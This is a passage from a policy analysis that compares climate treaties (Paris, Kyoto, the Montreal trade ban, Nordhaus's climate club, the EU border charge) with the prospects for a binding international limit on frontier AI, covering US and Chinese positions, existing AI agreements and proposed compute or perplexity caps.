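The "should" in the fifth row was "shall" in the final draft. That wording would have made economy-wide targets a legal duty for developed countries. American lawyers noticed it on the last day and warned that the United States could not join, because a binding target would have had to go to the Senate. An official read out the change to the conference as a correction of an error. The new wording allowed President Obama to join on his own authority, and he did so in September 2016.

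The Paris Agreement has no penalties like Kyoto's. A committee of experts oversees compliance, but the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after governments adopted it, while Kyoto had taken more than seven years. The threshold for entry into force was similar, at 55 countries and 55 per cent of emissions, but the Paris percentage applied to global emissions, so China's and India's ratifications counted towards it.

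### Did pledges do better?

A study led by the statistician Adrian Raftery at the University of Washington, published in October 2025, examined the first decade of data under the Paris Agreement. World carbon intensity (emissions per dollar of GDP) fell by 3.1 per cent a year after the agreement, compared with 1.1 per cent before it. Total emissions still rose because economies grew faster than the researchers had expected.

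The growth rate at which emissions stay level shows why. If intensity falls by 3.1 per cent, each dollar of GDP produces 0.969 times as much carbon dioxide as the year before:

1 ÷ 0.969 = 1.032

Emissions rise whenever the world economy grows by more than about 3.2 per cent a year. Before the Paris Agreement, they rose whenever it grew by more than 1.1 per cent. China had reduced its carbon intensity by 36 per cent by 2024, but its emissions still rose because its economy grew by more than the 56 per cent that would have offset the reduction.

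Raftery's group also estimated that the chance of 3 degrees or more of warming by 2100 had dropped from 26 to 9 per cent since 2015, and that the chance of staying below 2 degrees had risen from 5 to 17 per cent. Raftery credits the Paris Agreement with changing the course of emissions, which is plausible, but comparing the years before and after 2015 cannot establish it. Solar and wind power grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and they might have done so without a treaty. The methods researchers used to study Kyoto do not help, because they require a group of countries outside the treaty, and almost every country joined the Paris Agreement.

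The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on the gap between pledges and climate goals. Its October 2026 report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), puts world greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the executive summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

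UNEP also compares the newest pledges with the cuts that the temperature goals require. All figures are relative to 2025.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2 degrees | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5 degrees by 2100 after exceeding it | 18% | 45% |

The world would warm by 2.8 degrees by 2100 on current policies and by 2.6 if countries kept all their pledges, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Since full compliance would reduce warming by only 0.2 degrees, broken promises are a smaller problem than countries promising too little, as critics of bottom-up designs predicted they would. Some countries are not even meeting their procedural duties, since only about two-thirds had submitted a new pledge.

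It may be fairer to judge the pledges by whether projected warming is falling. UNEP found a year earlier that projected warming under current policies had dropped by about 1 degree since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Nothing comparable happened under Kyoto, but solar panels were far more expensive then, and China's economy was growing much faster.

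Pledges clearly did better than caps at getting countries to take part. The evidence suggests that they did no worse at reducing emissions, and perhaps somewhat better, because even a small effect on nearly all of the world's emissions can outweigh a larger one on 14 per cent of them. Aldy and colleagues made this case for "broad but shallow" agreements in 2003. The comparison provides little evidence on whether binding caps would have worked better with the same membership, since governments never managed to get that many countries to accept them.

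### The American exits

The need to keep the United States in shaped much of the Paris Agreement's design, but the country has since withdrawn from it twice. President Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, and President Joe Biden brought it back within months. On 27 January 2025, a week into Trump's second term, the United States gave notice again. This second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the UN's official notice, *United States of America* (2025).

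By then Trump had also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 Convention itself. It was among 66 international organisations and treaties covered by a memorandum he signed on 7 January 2026, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The UN received the notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States had been the first industrialised country to ratify the Convention. It is also the only country ever to announce that it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, published after the memorandum.

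Neither treaty was forcing the United States to cut emissions. It could have stayed in Paris and missed its target without penalty, much as Canada could have stayed in Kyoto and refused to buy allowances. Weakening the duties further would hardly have helped keep the country in, because so little was left to weaken. The light duties also made leaving easier. Obama and Biden could join Paris without Senate approval because it required so little of the country, and for the same reason Congress had passed no law implementing it that might have constrained a later president.

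Raftery's group calculated that if every other country met its pledge, American inaction would add 0.1 degrees of warming and lower the chance of staying below 2 degrees from 34 to 27 per cent. The lead author for UNEP's 2026 report also estimated the effect of the American policy change at about 0.1 degrees. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered.

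Still, the Paris Agreement survived the United States' withdrawal. After the United States left Kyoto, Russia and Japan could each delay the treaty's entry into force and demand concessions. Paris was already in force when the United States left, and a withdrawal could not undo that, so no remaining country gained a veto.

### What the International Court of Justice said

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate obligations at the request of the UN General Assembly. According to *Climate*, a summary by the UN information office UNRIC, the court counted the Kyoto Protocol among the legally binding climate treaties, along with the Convention and the Paris Agreement.

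The court held that the Protocol remains in force even though governments never agreed on a third commitment period, and that its parties must comply with the provisions that still apply. The ruling leaves general duties in place, such as running climate programmes and cooperating on research, but does not revive the expired caps. In principle, countries also remain responsible for any past breach, though there may be few to pursue because every country that stayed bound through the first period complied.

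The opinion matters more for Paris. Countries must take climate measures with "due diligence", according to a commentary published by the American Society of International Law. The court also held that governments may not pledge whatever they like. Each pledge must be as ambitious as the country can manage, and together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. Missing a target still does not by itself break the treaty, but pledging far too little or making no serious effort might.

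A state that leaves the treaties still has some duties. The court found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty, also requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate. However, an advisory opinion is not binding, and the court can rule against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

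## Making it costly to stay out: thresholds, trade measures and clubs

Kyoto had a penalty for members that exceeded their caps but none for countries outside the treaty, so the United States lost no trade by refusing to join, and Canada lost none by leaving. A penalty for staying out matters because a country that gains from a treaty can gain even more by letting others carry it out.

### Why a country that gains may still refuse

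No outside authority can enforce a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore looked for agreements that last because no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. His models suggested that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A small example shows why. Ten identical states can each cut their emissions or not. Cutting costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would pay 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. When several states cut, the gains are:

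| Number of states that cut | Gain to each state that cuts | Gain to each state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

A group of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop too, and the leaver ends up with nothing instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join, because each already gains 4 and would gain only 1.5 as the fifth member.

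All ten states would be much better off if they all cut emissions, gaining 6.5 each. But a state that left on its own would get 9, because the other nine would still gain 5.5 each and so would keep cutting. The same incentive to leave would break up any group larger than four. A group of four is stable, but it produces a total gain of 26 for the ten states, out of a possible 65.

A penalty on outsiders can remove the temptation:

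gain from leaving the full group: 9 − 6.5 = 2.5

With a penalty of 2.5, a leaver is no better off than before, and with a higher one it is worse off.

In the example, the states know all the costs and benefits, care only about their own gains and face an all-or-nothing choice. They keep their promises once they join, and they do not pay each other to take part. Members are also assumed to impose the penalty, at no cost to themselves and without retaliation from the outsider. Most of the dispute over trade measures concerns these last three assumptions.

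Letting members choose how deeply to cut does not help much. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated that ten identical countries would then form five pairs, and that the average carbon price would reach only a fifth of the best level for the world. He also cites Barrett's 2003 book on environmental treaties, which found very few that got countries to contribute much more to a shared benefit than they would have anyway. Those few all had penalties from outside the problem itself, such as trade measures.

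### What a threshold can and cannot do

A threshold deters states from staying out only if they believe the others will not cut without them. If ten states agreed that nobody would cut unless all ten did, a state that refused would get 0 instead of 9. But once one state has refused, the other nine can still gain 5.5 each by going ahead, so their threat not to cut is hard to believe. Kyoto's members did go ahead without the United States. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concluded that making the caps conditional on enough ratifications had little effect on what countries did.

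A threshold is more useful when combined with a penalty. Suppose that each member's trade measures reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.4. Four members would impose a total loss of 1.6, which is less than the 2.5 a state gains by staying out, so a fifth would not join. Seven would impose a loss of 2.8, enough to outweigh that gain. If the treaty took effect only with seven members, the other three would therefore want to join.

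### Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 banned trade between members and non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals and in products containing them. Governments also considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Experts found this impracticable, and governments never adopted it.

According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. He thinks countries believed the threat because members would have benefited from carrying it out. If members had cut production while still trading freely with outsiders, factories could have moved abroad and sold the same goods back to them, and the ban would have prevented this leakage.

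It is hard to know how much the threat of a trade ban achieved, since it was never carried out and countries had other reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries got easier limits at first, and a fund paid their costs of complying. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. Substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable. The ban probably helped, but we can't conclude from Montreal that a similar one would bring in a country for which the cuts were expensive.

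Kyoto's negotiators could not simply have copied the ban. Customs officers can check whether a product contains a banned chemical, but they cannot tell from a steel beam how much coal was used to make it. Even identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, for example because their factories get electricity from different sources.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus avoided this problem with a tariff that can ignore the emissions from individual products because its purpose is to get countries to join a climate club. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as 25 dollars a tonne, and each would choose how to reach it. They would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

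He tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. For each combination, he looked for a set of members that no group of countries would want to change. Without a tariff, none joined at any carbon price.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if everyone joins | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full membership at about 2–3% |
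| $25 | 18% | Full membership at about 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some countries stay out even at 10% |

The club works badly at a carbon price of 100 dollars because membership becomes much more expensive while the tariff hurts no more than before. A country as large as the United States or China, if it considered only the damage to itself, might want a carbon price about a tenth as high as the best one for the world. Joining would raise its price from 2.50 to 25 dollars in a 25-dollar club, but from 10 to 100 dollars in a 100-dollar club, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. Once some countries stay out, fewer members charge the tariff, which weakens the penalty further.

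Nordhaus also worked out the choice facing the United States if the other high-income countries had formed a club with a $25 carbon price and a 4 per cent tariff. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
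| Effect of the tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would be 8.2 billion dollars better off outside the club without the tariff, but 44.1 billion better off inside with it. Most of the change comes from the 36.7 billion it would gain from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders, a gain that would shrink as they joined. But the 15.6 billion it would lose by staying out would outweigh the 8.2 billion on its own.

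Nordhaus also simulated Kyoto as a club of the capped countries with no tariff, and the club collapsed in every run. The actual protocol held up better, since European countries accepted a second round of caps and Japan paid to comply with its first. The model assumes countries pursue only their own economic interest, so it leaves out whatever persuaded these governments. It explains the American refusal better than it explains European behaviour.

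### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the nearest existing measure to a climate trade penalty. It puts a charge on the emissions from producing imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), the EU created it to replace the free emission permits that had protected its industries from competitors with lower carbon costs, and it has been fully in force since January 2026.

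Importers can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad. Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU's carbon price is 80 euros and the producer has paid 30 euros a tonne at home. Ignoring the free permits that the EU is still replacing, the charge would be:

2 × (80 − 30) = 100 euros

If the producer's government raised its own carbon price to 80 euros, that government would collect that 100 euros, not the EU. This gives governments a reason to price carbon. The EU published detailed rules for the deductions in November 2026 and explicitly included Turkey's emissions trading system, as Haas (2026) reported in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*.

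On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the carbon border charge to 417 more products from 2028, mostly industrial goods with a high steel or aluminium content. A product qualifies only if carbon costs make up at least 5 per cent of its total cost and imports supply at least a tenth of the EU market. The annual value of the imports covered would rise from 111 billion to 265 billion euros, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The governments and the Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally. Norway and Iceland will apply the charge from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026).

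Unlike a club penalty, the EU charge depends on the emissions from making a product. A country cannot escape it by signing a treaty, and a country with no climate policy pays little on steel made with clean power. Nordhaus found that charges of this kind would do little to increase participation, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates. The EU charge is better suited to reducing leakage, which makes it easier for the EU to keep its own carbon price high.

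| Measure | Cost to an outsider | What it had that Kyoto lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal's trade ban | Loses trade with members in the chemicals and products containing them | A penalty that members would gain from imposing |
| Nordhaus's club (proposed) | Pays a tariff on all its exports to members | A penalty larger than the gain from staying out, at moderate carbon prices |
| EU border charge | Pays for the emissions from making certain exports | Protection for industries that face a carbon price at home |

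### Trade law and retaliation

Nordhaus accepted that his tariff would conflict with existing trade law, and he proposed amending the law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But the countries the tariff is meant to pressure also belong to the trading system and would have little reason to agree. The amendment would therefore face much the same participation problem as the climate treaty.

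A charge based on emissions is easier to defend. Law360's *EU Must Walk Tightrope With Carbon Tax Under WTO Rules* reports that the EU lawmakers behind the border charge say it complies with WTO rules, although experts think treating all traders equally can be tricky in practice. Equal treatment also prevents the EU from exempting friendly countries. Beer (2026) reported in *Carbon Tax Exemption for Canada Would Break World Trade Rules, EU Law* that exempting Canada would break both.

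Even a lawful charge can provoke a large country. In October 2026 the US Trade Representative's office was examining whether the EU charge and its planned expansion harm American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned that the charge could also start a trade war with India.

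A penalty may not be worth imposing if the target retaliates. In the ten-state example, each of the nine members gains 1 when the tenth joins. If each member loses more than that in a trade fight, they are all worse off even if the tenth state then joins. Nordhaus assumed no retaliation in his results, and he warned that a club would be justified only if its benefits were worth the danger to the trading system.

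Supporters of trade penalties can point to the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. After the WTO ruled against the tariffs, the EU prepared its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start in December 2003. Barrett sees this as a penalty that worked without being imposed. However, the United States had accepted the WTO's rules on retaliation when it joined, and it has accepted nothing similar for climate policy.

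The threat of retaliation has not stopped the EU so far. Its negotiators agreed to expand the border charge less than two months after the American investigation became public.

### Would members carry out the threat?

Barrett argues that a trade penalty has to be severe to change a country's mind, but that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. A penalty can also lack legitimacy if a few rich countries decide what everyone else must do, and it may then only start a trade war. Governments that expect penalties may weaken the treaty's demands so that they never face them. The penalty has to apply to members that break their promises as well as to outsiders, or countries could avoid it by joining and then doing nothing.

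Nordhaus argues that the threat of a small tariff is credible because the tariff can benefit the members that impose it. Foreign sellers bear part of the cost. This is an advantage over most sanctions, but it depends on the tariff staying small and on nobody retaliating.

In June 2026 the EU's governments backed a power for the European Commission to exempt goods from the border charge, but raised the financial threshold for using it, according to Makuch (2026), in *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch*. The December deal allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The same deal would more than double the value of the imports covered, though an exporter might reasonably hope that a sharp rise in prices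 would bring it relief.

Barrett's own solution is to negotiate his common standards separately for each industry that trades heavily, such as aluminium, steel and cement. Members would restrict trade in the industry's products with countries that stayed out, and would have a commercial reason to carry out this threat, as under the Montreal Protocol. Poorer countries would get financial help, which would make the threat fairer. Aluminium looks especially suitable because twelve countries produce 82 per cent of the world's supply, using only two smelting technologies.

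These agreements would not cover most of the power sector, where Barrett thinks emissions must fall substantially. Countries rarely trade electricity, so trade restrictions would have little effect on it. He would leave those cuts to national laws and have governments compare their efforts and cooperate on new technology.

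## Limits on frontier AI: which states would have to agree, and what they have said

A binding limit on frontier AI, the most capable general models, would depend on the United States even more than Kyoto did, because most of the leading developers and most of the known computing capacity are there. The US president says he opposes international regulation of AI. China, the other main host, calls for cooperation on safety but has not proposed a cap. No international agreement restricts how powerful a model anyone may build.

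### What a limit would restrict

Kyoto capped emissions in tonnes of greenhouse gas. To cap AI, governments would first have to choose what to measure. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A treaty could also limit how many advanced chips a country runs, or forbid companies to train models beyond some level of ability until they have shown adequate safeguards. All of these limits would restrict development, unlike rules about use, such as a duty to label fake videos.

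Either the state where a developer is based or the state where its data centres are could enforce a limit on AI development, and these are not always the same state. In November 2026 the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A treaty that counted only machines in China would miss any computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

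### Who hosts the developers and the computers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. China has the strongest group of competitors, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. France has one notable developer, Mistral.

National shares of computing capacity are harder to establish because companies keep much of this information secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the large AI systems it identified, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since.

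A newer comparison also suggests a wide gap. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, so it doesn't show China's share of total capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

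The United States had a much smaller share of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold:

| What counts towards the threshold | American share | Share left without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries' carbon dioxide, 1990 | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Capacity of known large AI systems, March 2025 | About 75% | About 25% |

Kyoto's 55 per cent emissions threshold was just low enough for the other countries to bring the protocol into force without the United States. If an AI treaty set the same threshold for computing capacity, those countries would have less than half the required share. The United States could meet the threshold alone, and China's ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above about 85 per cent.

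Because of the gap, a treaty that set the same ceiling for everyone would probably constrain American companies first. That gives Washington a reason to refuse and Beijing a reason to sound cooperative, whatever either government thinks about the danger.

### What the United States has said

President Trump said at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

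The White House press pool recorded one word differently. In its version, quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), Trump opposed "robust regulation", which would cover strict domestic rules too. Either version rules out a treaty that caps development.

The United States had already taken this position in September 2025, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that it rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Earlier that year, China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit and the United States declined to. The declaration contained no limits, so the burden of meeting one was not the reason for the refusal.

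### What China has said

Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the same day he told APEC leaders that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth, and called for wider use of AI in industry.

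China has put more effort into building partnerships than into proposing restrictions. In July 2025 it published an action plan on global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai a year later. These initiatives do not commit China to any limit on its own models.

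It is unclear whether China would accept a binding limit on frontier AI if the United States offered one. At Copenhagen, China wanted binding emission caps for other countries but refused one for itself. Because the United States has refused a binding limit on AI, Beijing can now call for safety without having to say whether it would accept one.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held AI safety talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. They agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials met again in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

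That visit produced two agreements. The countries set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The American text has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI".

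Neither agreement restricts anything, and even the channel is vague. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Such an agreement would govern how armed forces use AI but would not limit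 how capable AI becomes.

The talks have not removed the distrust between the United States and China. In the spring, Kratsios wrote a memo alleging that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI in "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI and argued that this would only make China more self-sufficient. The Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

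### The agreements that already exist

Governments have adopted many international texts on AI since 2019, but nearly all are voluntary. The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026 but none had ratified it, so it was not legally binding on anyone.

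The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, so no large AI power can block it. The threshold can be this low because the convention requires little of developers and doesn't limit the size of the models they train. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Governments can also exempt activities that protect national security.

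| Text | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI principles (2019) | Voluntary | Adopted | Adopted |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Signed under Biden, not ratified | Not signed |
| Paris summit declaration (2025) | Voluntary | Refused | Signed |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | Advisory | Voted against its membership | Voted for its membership |

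The G20 principles follow a recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. 193 countries adopted a similar recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Golpayegani and colleagues describe these texts as political commitments that place no direct legal obligation on states or companies.

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI safety summit, in Britain, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. It is still the clearest statement on the subject that both the United States and China have signed. At the next summit, in Seoul, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit did not move towards binding requirements, although some observers had expected it to.

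In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could help governments agree on the facts, as scientific assessments did for climate change, but it has no power to restrict anyone.

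The EU's AI Act is binding, and it reaches foreign companies whose systems affect people in the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it can still train as large a model as it likes. The Act is an EU law rather than a treaty, and a company could avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe.

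### The argument that a treaty is out of reach

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States wants nothing from other countries on AI regulation and could restrict its developers with its own laws if it decided to. He thinks treaty advocates wrongly assume that the major powers all want some agreement and only need the right design.

This objection is deeper than the free-rider problem that weakened Kyoto. In the earlier example, all ten states gained if they all cut emissions. The largest state has no such gain to protect if it believes that even full cooperation would leave it worse off.

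Leicht doubts that other countries could fill the gap. Governments that want American chips and models will hesitate to back a Chinese plan that Washington opposes. Middle powers such as Britain and France have little leverage, and the leading countries may suspect them of using a treaty to catch up.

Timing is another obstacle. Governments' priorities change each time AI surprises them, and a bargain about jobs or copyright may look irrelevant once they are worried about cyberattacks. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about product safety and nearly failed when heads of government started to pay attention. Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force, and a treaty on training compute that took as long would probably be out of date before it took effect.

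Leicht instead expects governments to react to crises with narrow, hurried deals between leaders. His examples include the 1922 naval treaty, which the powers signed when the arms race had become too expensive, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. The American and Chinese leaders negotiated directly, and one of the few results was a channel for incidents. Such deals can leave much unsettled, as did the Copenhagen Accord, which leaders wrote in about a day.

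### The argument that a treaty would be unwise

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, favour dialogue but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding constraints. They see the American lead in AI as central to the country's security. They argue that if the United States slowed down, rivals would use the time to catch up, because authoritarian governments will not keep their promises when their security is at stake.

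They also argue that countries could never agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, since people within a single country cannot. This is a good objection to a treaty about values but a much weaker one to a cap on training compute, because governments can agree on a number without agreeing on what AI should value.

Their case on verification is stronger. Nuclear inspectors can look for material and equipment that are scarce and hard to move, but inspectors checking an AI treaty might need access to models, data and code that companies and governments guard closely. Leicht agrees this is a serious political obstacle, even though researchers have made progress on the technical methods.

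How much access inspectors need depends on what the treaty limits. Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Horinger and Colossus 2 from the outside, so the largest sites are evidently hard to hide. But inspectors can't tell from a site's estimated size what its owner is training there, and a developer could spread the work over several smaller sites.

Kyoto offers some evidence against the claim that states will simply cheat. Every country that remained bound through the first commitment period complied, and the governments that did not want to meet their caps stayed out or left openly. The comparison with AI is limited, because complying with Kyoto was cheap and a secret AI project might give a state a military advantage, which missing a carbon target does not.

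### Signs that the positions could change

The American public is more favourable to limits than the president is. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

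The pollsters did not ask whether people would accept a treaty that also slowed American companies, or one that China might break. A treaty would still need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but support from both parties would be an advantage that Kyoto never had there.

Some developers are asking for limits too. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, criticised their suggested measure but offered to work with them. Unlike the American manufacturers and unions that fought Kyoto, some companies facing a cap are proposing one. However, any developer could abandon such an agreement, and it would not bind a competitor that never joined.

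Trump's position may be less fixed than his speeches suggest. He rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen less than two months after agreeing to a dialogue on AI risks with China, the country he most wants to beat. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted the same contrast in September. The talks show that both governments see some shared danger, but so far neither has offered to build less because of it.

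## Writing a limit on frontier AI that expects refusals

No government has proposed a binding limit on frontier AI, so the existing drafts come from researchers. The most detailed is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop, possibly for decades, development towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

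*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and adds a milder one. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under audit, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses how a limit should loosen or end.

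### What to count

A tonne of carbon dioxide did the same damage in 2012 as in 1997, so Kyoto's unit kept its meaning. Training compute does not, because developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Suppose these improvements make each operation three times as productive every year. After five years, a limit of 10^24 operations would allow a model that would have needed far more at the start:

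10^24 × 3^5 = 2.43 × 10^26 operations

Most proposals limit training compute anyway because it is the easiest thing to check, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. To keep better training methods from weakening the limit, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. This seems the weaker half of their plan, because it is harder for inspectors to detect a method that one person can memorise than to count chips.

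In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats a model's ability to predict text as the source of most of its other abilities. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model typically gives to the word that actually comes next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability of the correct word

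A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so under a limit, each developer would promise not to go below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips.

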